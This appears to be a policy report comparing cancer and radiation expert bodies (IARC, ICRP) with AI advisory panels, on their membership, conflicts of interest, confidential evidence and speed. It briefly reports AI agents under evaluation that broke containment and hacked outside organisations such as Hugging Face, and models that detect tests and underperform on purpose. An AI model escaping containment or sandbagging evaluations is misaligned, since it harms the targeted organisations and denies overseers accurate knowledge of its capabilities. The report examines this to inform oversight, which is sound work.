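*Summary of the Evidence* (2026), by the European Committee on Radiation Risk, a private group despite its name, claims that current law is wrong by a factor of up to 1,000 and that this has caused more than 5 million cancer deaths since 1950. The document is addressed partly to anti-nuclear campaigners. If ICRP's figure were 1,000 times too low for all radiation, one year of natural background, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts worldwide including radon, would eventually kill about 12 per cent of the population. The claim could hold only for particular kinds of exposure, such as certain radioactive substances inside the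 body, and would need strong evidence for each.

### How scientific bodies have replied

ICRP defends the LNT model as a tool for making decisions. Its memorandum *Essentials of the system of radiological protection* (2025) argues that the model permits "prudent" policy by acknowledging uncertainty without ignoring potential harm. ICRP's Chair, Werner Rühm, described LNT to American health physicists in July 2026 as a practical framework for policy under uncertainty, according to ICRP (2026). HERCA, the association of Europe's radiation protection authorities, also supports the model, in a statement that it linked to the need for regulators to remain independent.

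The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, chartered by Congress, reviewed 29 epidemiological studies in 2018. It judged that 20 gave LNT at least weak to moderate support, five gave none and four were inconclusive. It found no alternative more practical or prudent for radiation protection. In 2005, France's academies of science and medicine had doubted that LNT was valid below 100 millisieverts, and even more so below 10, mainly because of what biologists had learned about cell repair. The French academies put more weight on laboratory biology and the American council more on studies of people, and the data alone do not show which weighting is right.

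### Why new studies may not end the dispute

ICRP acknowledged in the 1960s that its assumption of no threshold might be wrong, but adopted it because it was satisfied that doing so was unlikely to underestimate the risk. Its reasoning therefore allows for evidence that small doses are safer than LNT predicts, but evidence that they are more dangerous refutes it. This makes INWORKS a more serious challenge to ICRP than anything its critics have said about hormesis.

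The Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* calls the LNT model "trans-scientific", a term for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. It argues that replacing the model would take decades and would not settle how much risk is appropriate.

A person's view of LNT is a poor guide to the limit they would choose. Devanney rejects LNT, yet calls the Idaho limits "reckless" and wants stricter, daily limits. The NRC keeps a linear model but proposes to relax the duties that apply below the limits. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power, backs the NRC's decision to keep LNT. In its *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA* (2026), the America First Policy Institute asks for further review of both LNT and the limits.

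New data can still narrow the range of plausible slopes. ICRP could publish the limit that each slope would imply. If the true slope were twice as steep as assumed, keeping to the 3.6 per cent risk that ICRP tolerated in 1990 would require a limit of about 10 millisieverts a year. If it were half as steep, the limit would be about 40. Critics could then say whether they disputed the slope or the 3.6 per cent. An AI panel whose estimates of harm depend on a similar assumption could also publish the limit implied by each plausible value.

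## How a classification or a limit becomes a rule

IARC's classifications and ICRP's dose limits bind nobody until a government, or another body with legal powers, adopts them. Some laws adopt IARC's classifications automatically, so no official reconsiders the evidence. ICRP's dose limits usually pass through two or three other organisations before they become binding, and each can change them.

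### From an IARC group to a warning label

An IARC classification becomes a rule most directly in California. Under Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, the state keeps a public list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list must include substances covered by a provision of the state's Labor Code, which applies to those that IARC has identified as human or animal carcinogens. The state must therefore list chemicals in Groups 1 and 2A, and those in Group 2B if the animal evidence is sufficient. Officials invite comments only on whether IARC made the finding, and they disregard arguments that the finding was wrong.

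Once the state has listed a chemical, businesses with ten or more employees have a year to start warning people they expose to it. They don't have to warn anyone if the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. California's scientists calculate that level for many chemicals, and for glyphosate they set it at 1.1 milligrams a day. California takes the hazard classification from IARC and adds the risk estimate that IARC's Working Groups are not allowed to make. But a business has to prove that exposure from its product stays below that level, private citizens can sue, and penalties reach $2,500 a day per violation, so many companies print the warning as a precaution.

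Monsanto challenged this route after California proposed to list glyphosate. It argued that voters had handed lawmaking to a foreign body they could not hold to account. A state appeals court rejected the argument in 2018 because the voters and legislature had made the policy choice themselves and left IARC only to find facts. Although glyphosate stayed on the list, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2023 that California could not make companies print a cancer warning for it. The court reasoned that most regulators disagreed with IARC, so the warning was not an uncontroversial statement of fact.

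An IARC finding also has one automatic effect under American workplace rules, which require the supplier of a hazardous chemical to state on its safety data sheet whether IARC has found it to be a potential carcinogen. Limiting how much of the chemical workers may breathe in requires a separate rule. Since a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, the workplace safety regulator has had to show a significant risk before it can set such a limit.

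The European Union classifies chemicals itself, and IARC's findings have no automatic effect there. IARC put crystalline silica, a dust common in mining and construction, in Group 1 in 1997. Twenty years later, the EU added work that generates the dust to its directive on workplace carcinogens.

Elsewhere, governments mostly use IARC's work by choice. In a brochure on its value to the United States, IARC (2026) counts about 1,530 documents from American government bodies since 2005 that cite its studies or evaluations. They include guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on nitrosamines, a family of impurities in medicines. The count shows how widely officials read IARC, but it would also include any document that cites a classification to reject it.

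### From an ICRP limit to national law

ICRP's limits first enter the International Basic Safety Standards, whose current version the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2014 with seven other organisations, including WHO. The standards repeat ICRP's limits for workers and the public, including the lower limit for the lens of the eye that ICRP recommended in 2011. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and countries in projects that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, each country decides whether to follow them.

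EU law makes the limits compulsory. The Euratom treaty of 1957, which governs nuclear energy, requires uniform basic standards for protecting workers and the public. The current directive dates from December 2013, and member states had until February 2018 to write it into national law. It is slightly stricter than ICRP because it caps a worker's dose at 20 millisieverts in any single year, whereas ICRP treats 20 as a five-year average. National authorities may allow up to 50 in one year in special circumstances, as long as the five-year average stays within 20.

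Member states may set stricter limits, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in 1992 when the European Commission sued Belgium over its limits for students and apprentices. Germany adds a career limit of 400 millisieverts, which a worker at the full annual limit would reach in 20 years. ICRP, working from the same science, had judged about 1,000 millisieverts over a working life to be just tolerable.

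The table compares the routes.

| Route | What follows automatically | What the government still decides |
|---|---|---|
| IARC to California's Proposition 65 | Listing of chemicals in Groups 1 and 2A, and in 2B with sufficient animal evidence | The exposure below which businesses need not warn |
| IARC to American safety data sheets | Suppliers must disclose IARC's finding | Whether to limit exposure, and at what level |
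| IARC to EU chemicals law | Nothing | Classification and limits |
| ICRP to the IAEA standards | Nothing, until the IAEA and its partners adopt a limit | Whether to follow the standards outside IAEA projects |
| ICRP to the Euratom directive | Nothing, until EU ministers adopt a limit; national law must then be at least as strict | Stricter limits, and when to allow exceptions |
| ICRP to American law | Nothing | Everything |

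The European route is slow even though it is compulsory. Nearly seven years passed between ICRP's statement on the eye and the deadline for national law. The United States kept its old limits of 150 millisieverts for the lens and 50 for the whole body.

An automatic rule saves those years, but it also makes the expert finding more consequential. A company that wants to keep its chemical off California's list cannot ask the state to weigh the evidence again, so it has a strong reason to fight the classification. If a government has to decide separately whether to regulate, some of that pressure falls on the government. The EU chose to require a separate decision for AI, so a qualified alert from its Scientific Panel allows the Commission to act but does not require it to.

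### Aspartame, July 2023

On 14 July 2023, IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) announced separate findings on aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B). JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, unchanged since 1981.

IARC graded all three streams of evidence on aspartame as limited. The human evidence came mainly from three studies in Europe and the United States that linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer. JECFA reviewed much the same studies and found no convincing evidence of harm. It also noted that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances that people absorb from ordinary food.

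The acceptable intake comes from animal tests. Rats that ate 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day showed no ill effects, and JECFA divided that dose by 100 as a safety margin. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, the daily amount is

70 × 40 = 2,800 mg

A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the acceptable daily intake, assuming none from other food. A child of 20 kilograms would reach it at about three or four cans. WHO publicised only the adult figure, although the child's is the one a family might plausibly exceed.

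This method assumes that aspartame, unlike radiation in ICRP's model, has a threshold below which it does no harm. Without a threshold, dividing by 100 would reduce the risk but not remove it. JECFA could use a threshold because it was not persuaded that aspartame causes cancer.

The paired release gave readers the hazard classification and the acceptable intake on the same day. After IARC classified glyphosate, readers waited more than a year for the corresponding FAO/WHO panel to report on residues in food. Expressing the intake as a number of cans also gave people a sense of scale.

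The timing failed in one respect, because Reuters reported the classification on 29 June, while JECFA was still meeting, and for two weeks the public had only IARC's finding. The advice was also muddled. WHO's nutrition director recommended "a bit of moderation", which neither panel had done, and in May WHO had advised against using sweeteners to control weight. The two findings were also not quite as consistent as the release suggested, because IARC and JECFA had judged the human studies somewhat differently. The FDA openly disagreed with IARC's reading of those studies and kept its own, higher intake limit of 50 milligrams per kilogram.

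Aspartame's Group 2B classification did not put it on California's list, because the animal evidence was limited. Vinclozolin, also in Group 2B, meets the test for listing because its animal evidence is sufficient.

### The procedure that IARC and WHO updated in 2026

In 2017, the glyphosate dispute led IARC's Governing Council and the World Health Assembly to ask for better coordination between IARC and WHO headquarters. The two have worked under an interim procedure since 2018, and aspartame was an early test of it. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) sets out a revised version that both agreed to.

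Before IARC announces which agents it will review, WHO has three weeks to comment on the list. WHO can ask IARC to withdraw an agent if it has recently assessed the risk, or is about to, and thinks an IARC review would add nothing. For agents in food, IARC must also agree on the timing with the staff who serve JECFA and the FAO/WHO panel on pesticide residues.

WHO may appoint a staff member to the secretariat of each meeting. That person can read the confidential working papers, is expected to stay for all eight days, and helps guide the Working Group through the Preamble's procedure, but only the Working Group grades the evidence. It would still be awkward for a WHO official to guide the review of a chemical that their own department had just declared safe. WHO and IARC staff fill in a simplified declaration of interests.

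There are three plans for announcing a result:

- Under the *standard* plan, IARC publishes on its own website and social media and doesn't approach journalists.
- Under the *enhanced* plan, IARC expects press interest and prepares a press release. WHO has five working days to comment on the draft, and its silence counts as agreement.
- Under the *joint* plan, IARC and WHO release their findings together and agree on who will speak to the press. This suits cases like aspartame, where a hazard finding and a risk assessment are ready at about the same time.

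The Working Group and IARC's scientists write the scientific summary in *The Lancet Oncology*, without WHO's involvement. According to the procedure, these summaries include any significant minority view, a firmer commitment than the one in the Preamble for the full volume.

IARC's Director makes the final decision on which agents to review and when, and on what the press release contains. This settles most possible deadlocks in IARC's favour, although the text leaves unclear how the Director's authority fits with the duty to agree timing for food. Under the enhanced plan, the result also goes under embargo to WHO's regional offices, the Governing Council and other partners two working days early, and WHO may pass it to governments. Sharing the result this widely risks another leak like the aspartame one.

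### What the Governing Council decided

IARC asked its Governing Council, in which its member governments and WHO's Director-General have seats, to endorse the procedure, and the Council considered it on 28 May 2026. According to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026), Belgium, South Korea, Norway and Germany supported endorsement, and Canada welcomed the update. The United States was not prepared to adopt it and asked for another year.

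The American delegate, Julie Jolles, argued that JECFA and similar committees have the main responsibility for food safety, including cancer, and that IARC should not spend money duplicating their reviews. She also wanted IARC to distinguish more clearly between its scientific work and its communication, because the public might mistake its announcements for conclusions about risk.

Japan's delegate raised a narrower point about the procedure's instruction to affirm, "when applicable", that IARC's work is consistent with WHO's risk assessments. The delegate said that IARC and JECFA can reach different conclusions, since IARC considers every route of exposure and JECFA considers diet. An assurance of consistency would be misleading whenever the experts had disagreed, as they partly did over aspartame. Belgium supported the text but worried that detailed rules on communication could stop IARC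 from stating its findings plainly, which was the opposite of the American concern.

The chair concluded that there was no consensus and offered a weaker resolution, which the Council adopted. In it, the Council thanked IARC's staff and took note of "the progress made" on the new procedure but did not explicitly endorse it, although it had endorsed the interim version in 2018. IARC and WHO can still cooperate as they have agreed.

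### When a government withdraws its support

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and his administration considers the withdrawal complete as of January 2026. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues. WHO had still not confirmed the departure when the World Health Assembly opened in May 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Kicks off Annual Assembly Amid Hantavirus, Ebola Crises*.

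IARC has its own membership, and the United States still sat on its Council that month. But according to a news report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose cancer institute has been the main funder of the Monographs, is cutting ties with IARC. The report says NIH had not announced the decision and that joint research with other federal agencies would probably end too. IARC's April brochure still described NIH's support for the Monographs in the present tense, so the extent of the break is uncertain.

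Congress has threatened IARC's funding before. In 2018 a House committee withheld funding for IARC, then about $2 million a year, because of glyphosate (Williams, 2018, *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program*). This time IARC could also lose American experts and data. About 140 American experts contributed to its evaluations and its classification of tumours between 2020 and 2025, and INWORKS, its study of nuclear workers, depends partly on American dose records. In IARC's *Director's Report* (2026), Elisabete Weiderpass warned of growing financial pressure and said the Monographs in particular needed sustained investment. Iran's withdrawal from IARC was on the Council's agenda in May, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026). ICRP has no member states to lose, but its donors could stop giving.

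On 8 June, 11 days after the Council met, the American health department (HHS) published the *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*. IANS's *US says American agencies should lead health risk decisions* (2026) attributes the statement to HHS and the State Department. The statement says that international bodies' conclusions "should not automatically be treated as definitive in the United States". It accuses IARC of blurring hazard and risk and of advancing "politicized narratives", and gives the equating of red meat with tobacco as an example, though IARC has never put the two in the same group.

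The statement does not change any law. Until someone amended the existing rules, California would still have to list any chemical that IARC placed in Group 1, and suppliers would still have to disclose the finding to workers. The statement may affect court cases sooner. Legal Newsline suggests that if judges become less willing to accept IARC's findings, lawyers will find it harder to assemble mass claims like those over glyphosate.

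## AI panels that already exist: membership, access to evidence and speed

Governments already have three expert bodies to advise them on advanced AI. The European Union's Scientific Panel has the role most like IARC's, because it can warn a regulator about a particular model. The United Nations' panel and the International AI Safety Report review research on AI in general.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

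The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, appointed for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of European Economic Area countries, with at most three from each. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced 60 appointments on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission, most of the experts work in universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The experts nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

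The experts help develop tests of what models can do, support national authorities, and advise on which models pose a "systemic risk". *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that, under the AI Act, such a risk comes from the most capable models and can spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. Issuing one requires a simple majority of members, or 31 of 60. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to close it or take it further, though it can delay the start of this period by asking for more information. The AI Office can have the Commission demand documents from the developer, arrange an evaluation of the model, or require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. The panel cannot order any of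 these measures itself. Members may start an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested.

The AI Act's scientific panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 and mentions no alerts. The regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish, so the public might not hear of one straight away.

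So far the panel has mainly contributed to an inquiry into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to the two companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. At their November meeting, the members were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

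### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They produce one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see fit, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses.

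Governments appoint the UN panel's members, whereas ICRP elects its own. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts from the Secretary-General's list in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a UN press report, the United States voted against and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a bank.

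In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observed that developers define their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside verification. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the panel, states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings.

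The International AI Safety Report is older than both panels. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its more than 100 contributing experts, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies have commented on drafts. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's, so agreement among the three bodies would be weaker evidence than if they shared no members.

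| | IARC | ICRP | EU panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How strong is the evidence that this agent causes cancer? | How much radiation may people receive? | Does this model pose a systemic risk? | What does research show about AI's opportunities and risks? | What does research show about the risks of general-purpose AI? |
| Exclusion rule | People with a conflict of interest may not evaluate | Members withdraw from decisions that affect their interests | No employees or contractors of AI developers | No UN employees; others must disclose conflicts | Company staff may comment on drafts |
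| Evidence | Public only | Mostly published research | Public, plus company data if the AI Office agrees | Existing research | Existing research |
| Decision | Broad agreement | Approval by the Main Commission | Simple majority for an alert | Broad agreement | Writers decide on the content |
| Publication | Summary within weeks, full volume a year or more later | Draft for comment, then final report | Opinions, without trade secrets | Yearly report and briefs | Yearly report and shorter updates |
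| Time taken | 20 months for atrazine, from priority list to classification | 8 years for the 2007 recommendations | No known alert in its first six months | 5 months from appointment to first report | About a year per edition |

No government has asked any of the three AI bodies to decide how much risk is tolerable, so they are a better guide to classifying models than to setting thresholds.

### What independence means for AI experts

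A panel on AI has fewer experts without industry ties to choose from than a panel on pesticides. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so many of the people who know how such models work are employed by a developer or recently were.

During their term, the EU's experts may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". The European Commission could therefore decide that a small contract is harmless. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) stated the ban without the qualification about independence. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft of the regulation would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest.

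Experts must declare anything else that might compromise their independence, or appear to, including the interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. An expert may therefore own shares in a developer if they declare them. This rule is surprisingly lenient, because a verdict on a company's leading model could move its share price. The panel would lose no expertise if experts had to sell such shares before joining.

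Research funding is harder to deal with because the bar covers an expert's own contracts but does not mention the employer's. A member could come from a university laboratory that depends on a developer's grants, or from a testing organisation that examines unreleased models by agreement with their developers. IARC would ask how much the company pays and whether the expert's own research depends on the money. The AI Office could ask the same questions, and also ask about free access to models and computing power, which can matter as much to an AI researcher as cash.

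The bar also stops applying once a person leaves the job. Miles Brundage, one of the members, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Former employees know how developers test their models, and without them the panel would struggle to get that knowledge elsewhere. Requiring disclosure is better than excluding them, provided that they must disclose any shares they kept and any promise not to criticise the company.

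The EU differs most from IARC on advocacy. IARC kept Christopher Portier out of the glyphosate evaluation because he worked part-time for an environmental charity, whereas the EU's bar covers only ties to developers. The panel member Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Under IARC's practice, the Commission would have to consider whether working for an organisation devoted to reducing AI risk could appear to bias a member's judgement of whether a model is dangerous. Excluding both the companies and their critics would leave few people who have tested the most advanced models. A panel could reasonably admit researchers from such groups, but it should ask those who have publicly called for action against a particular model to abstain from voting on it.

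The regulation does not currently require members with conflicts of interest to abstain. The Commission can consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, but every member may vote on an alert. The panel could require abstention in its rules of procedure, which it adopts with the agreement of its secretariat.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the Commission cannot manage these ties because developers have invested in think tanks and universities for so long. It also warns that companies will challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel* argues that the best experts often have industry grants or contracts to probe models for weaknesses, and that such ties are acceptable if enough members have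 none and the group as a whole is impartial.

Balance across the group protects the quality of advice, because 60 people can correct one another. It offers less protection in court, where a company may be able to attack a decision by pointing to just one member with an obvious stake. ICCL's legal point strongly supports abstention rules, but it does not justify excluding everyone whose university has taken a developer's money.

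The UN panel, by contrast, lets company employees sit as full members. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar anyone for having one. It also allows no more than two members with the same employer or nationality. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, although it explicitly covered potential and perceived conflicts. The resolution does not define the panel's procedures. *The UN's AI panel could shape global governance*, from the American Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles.

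In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the panel for publishing no individual declarations of interest. They asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when members must withdraw. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of having one. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture.

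Their request became more urgent in September because the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, unlike a general survey of research, was about a particular company, OpenAI. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Readers cannot tell who helped write the brief or whether anyone withdrew, though nothing suggests that these interests affected it.

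IARC's Invited Specialist role would suit AI better than either arrangement. A developer's engineers know how they ran a test, which tools they gave the model and what went wrong, and outsiders can rarely work this out from a published score. The EU panel can question these engineers at a public-interest hearing, which its chair may ask for if three members want one. An Invited Specialist would attend the whole discussion and could correct a misunderstanding before it affected the verdict.

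An AI panel would need to change the specialist's role in two ways. At an IARC meeting, members can check a specialist's claims against published studies. With an unreleased model, the developer's staff may be the only source, so the panel should record their factual answers in writing and hold the company to them. Employees of rival developers could gain from an unfavorable verdict and would also learn a competitor's secrets, so they could advise on testing methods in general and leave before the panel discusses a particular model.

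### Evidence that developers control

An AI panel that followed IARC's rule on public evidence could not use most of the tests that developers run on their own models. It would also have to exclude much of what companies publish, because a score in a launch document is often no more informative than the summary tables that the glyphosate Working Group refused to use.

The UN panel, which may only synthesise existing research, has reported that developers mostly design the safety tests they have to pass, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel relied on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it had corrected for the developers' influence. This criticism is only partly fair, since the report's chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group outside the companies. But those scores come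 from tests of mathematics and general science, which are of little use for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Developers also have better reasons for secrecy than pesticide companies do. Later models may memorise the answers to a published test, which makes the test useless. Detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one. Protecting trade secrets is a third reason, and the weakest from the public's point of view. A panel should ask which of these reasons applies to each document, because a company worried about memorisation can withhold the questions and still publish its method and results.

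Requiring developers to publish all their tests and results would probably make the evidence worse. It would let anyone check the panel's reasoning and stop companies from selecting the results that suited them. But it would also spoil the tests and spread dangerous details, and companies might test less if they had to publish every bad result. Governments could instead require developers to publish only that a test took place, with its date and purpose. This would avoid most of the harm and still make it harder to hide unwelcome results.

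The EU has chosen confidential access. A request for a developer's data goes through these steps:

1. The Commission appoints one member as rapporteur for a task, and usually two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members if all 60 places are filled, authorises the rapporteur to ask.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.
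4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request, taking trade secrets into account.
5. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the data from the developer.
6. The rapporteur and contributors, but no other members, see the data for a limited time.

The third step is awkward because a rapporteur may find it hard to prove that a document is needed without knowing what is in it. The sixth is a more serious weakness, because an alert needs 31 votes but at most three of the voters may have read the confidential evidence. In an IARC plenary, every member can look up every study. The EU panel's other members would have to trust three colleagues, who have signed a promise not to reveal what they read. The Commission could fix this by letting all members who intend to vote see the evidence under the same promise, or at least see a summary that the developer can edit only to remove secrets.

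The panel also needs the AI Office's consent to request evidence. An independent body should ideally be able to request evidence the regulator would prefer not to see, for instance if the regulator had already declared a model safe. The AI Office must give reasons for a refusal and report its decisions to the board of national governments that oversees the Act, which gives it some incentive to be reasonable.

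Documents cover only what the developer chose to test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about test results. The Commission can already appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also seeks advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, presumably tests that outsiders run inside a developer's systems.

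An AI panel has an advantage over IARC because an outside team with access to a model can repeat many automated tests in days, while nobody on a Working Group can repeat a two-year rat experiment before the meeting. Repeating the tests would at least show whether the developer had reported its results accurately. It might not show the model's full ability, because, as the UN panel warns, some models can detect when they are being tested and may perform below their ability.

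A panel that uses confidential evidence should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can. The EU already requires its panel's opinions to be published without the confidential parts. A useful summary would also state who saw the withheld evidence, why it was withheld, and roughly how much of the argument depended on it. METR's disclosure of Anthropic's redactions is a good precedent.

The panel could also give two verdicts, one based on the public evidence alone and one on everything it had seen. If the two matched, critics could check the reasoning, and any difference would show readers how much they were taking on trust. Two verdicts would have helped with glyphosate, where outsiders had to guess how much of the regulators' disagreement with IARC was due to the manufacturers' unpublished studies.

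The most practical way to judge a model is therefore to give a panel confidential access to the evidence and then publish a summary. Readers have to take more on trust than they do with IARC, so it matters more that the few people who see the evidence are independent.

### Keeping up with new models

IARC took 20 months to classify atrazine after putting it on its priority list. The delay did little harm to the science, because the chemical did not change in that time. AI companies, however, can release new models within months. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was given a cyberattack test in April 2026, and by June, as Tucker and colleagues mention, the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A panel that began work on Mythos Preview that April and moved at IARC's pace would reach a verdict in December 2027.

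The capabilities under review would change a great deal in that time. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is T months, then over t months the length grows by a factor of

2^(t/T)

If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about 7-fold over 20 months; if it doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold. Task length measures only one kind of ability, and nobody has shown that skill with biological weapons grows at the same rate. But even at the slower rate, a verdict on the older model would be a poor guide to the current one.

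The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because good evidence may come too late to act on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had already noted that the need for timely results would set the panel apart from most scientific bodies, whose fields change slowly.

IARC spent most of its 20 months on preparation. Part of that work was finding members and checking them for conflicts of interest, which a standing panel does once rather than for every case. Recruitment can still take a long time. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the call for members on 16 June 2025, almost a year before the appointments, and the panel first met in person in November 2026. If the Commission had started recruiting only when the Hugging Face incident occurred, it would have had no panel to consult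 until well into 2027.

Once in place, the standing panels worked faster. The EU panel had contributed to formal questions for two companies within seven weeks of its special meeting. The UN panel took five months to produce its first report. It then published its brief, as an "advance unedited version", in the same summer as the incident it examined. Writing questions and examining a past incident are both less demanding than classifying a model, because the questions require no verdict and the brief did not require the panel to decide what a model might be capable of.

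A standing panel is also more likely than a temporary one to become a closed group, as ICRP shows. The EU regulation limits the chair to two terms but sets no such limit for members. Because the panel is large, the Commission can partly offset this by assigning each case to a different rapporteur and contributors. Replacing a third of the panel at each renewal would also help, while keeping most of its experienced members.

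Even a quick panel could not examine every version of every model, but it could classify a family of models, as IARC can put a chemical in Group 2A because it works like a known carcinogen. If the panel found that one model could give novices serious help with a biological weapon, it could presume the same of every later and more capable model built on it. The developer could rebut the presumption with tests of the new version. Such a rebuttal would be reasonable for a small, cheap model that shares the family name.

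The same shortcut would be dangerous after a negative finding. More training, better tools or more computing time can give a model abilities that its predecessor lacked, so one version's failure is little evidence about the next. When developers release a model's parameters for download, outsiders can retrain it for malicious purposes, so the panel would have to judge what a capable user could turn the model into, as well as what it does on the day of release.

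A panel could also give a quick provisional verdict that expires on a set date. Anthropic did something similar when it treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold before it was sure the model had. Even Boobis and colleagues, who dislike IARC's scheme, see a use for quick, provisional classifications. The panel could issue its provisional verdict within a few weeks, based on the developer's tests and a few of its own, and then replace it with a fuller one.

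If a verdict lasted six months, the length of tasks that the best systems can complete would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in that time, at the growth rates the UN panel cites. If it lasted three months, the factor would be 1.3 to 1.7, but the panel would have to review each verdict four times a year. Six months seems manageable for a verdict on a model that stays unchanged, as long as a major update ends the verdict early.

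If the panel misses the date, a finding of danger should stand until the panel replaces it, while a finding that a model lacks a capability should lapse. If every verdict lapsed, a developer whose model had been found dangerous would gain by supplying data slowly. To protect developers from a slow panel, the rules could let them submit new tests at any time and give the panel a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, to respond.

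## Grading evidence about a dangerous AI capability and fixing a threshold

A panel that classifies AI models could copy the structure of IARC's method. It would define a capability, grade each kind of evidence separately, and convert the grades into a verdict with a table published in advance. The scheme described here is an illustration made up for this text, and no panel uses it. It has three evidence streams:

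- *People using the model.* Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, and reports of real incidents describe what attackers did with it. This stream corresponds to IARC's studies of cancer in humans.
- *Automated tests.* The model attempts the whole harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, without human help. These tests correspond to animal experiments.
- *Component skills.* Testers measure the separate abilities that the task requires, such as working out why an experiment failed. This evidence corresponds to IARC's mechanistic studies, because it indicates how a model could help.

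The panel would need to define the capability narrowly and specify who the users are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a lone novice mainly gains information and help with problems, while an organised group can combine the same help with skills and equipment it already has. IARC grades the evidence for each type of cancer separately, and the panel could do the same for each group of users.

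### Trials with people

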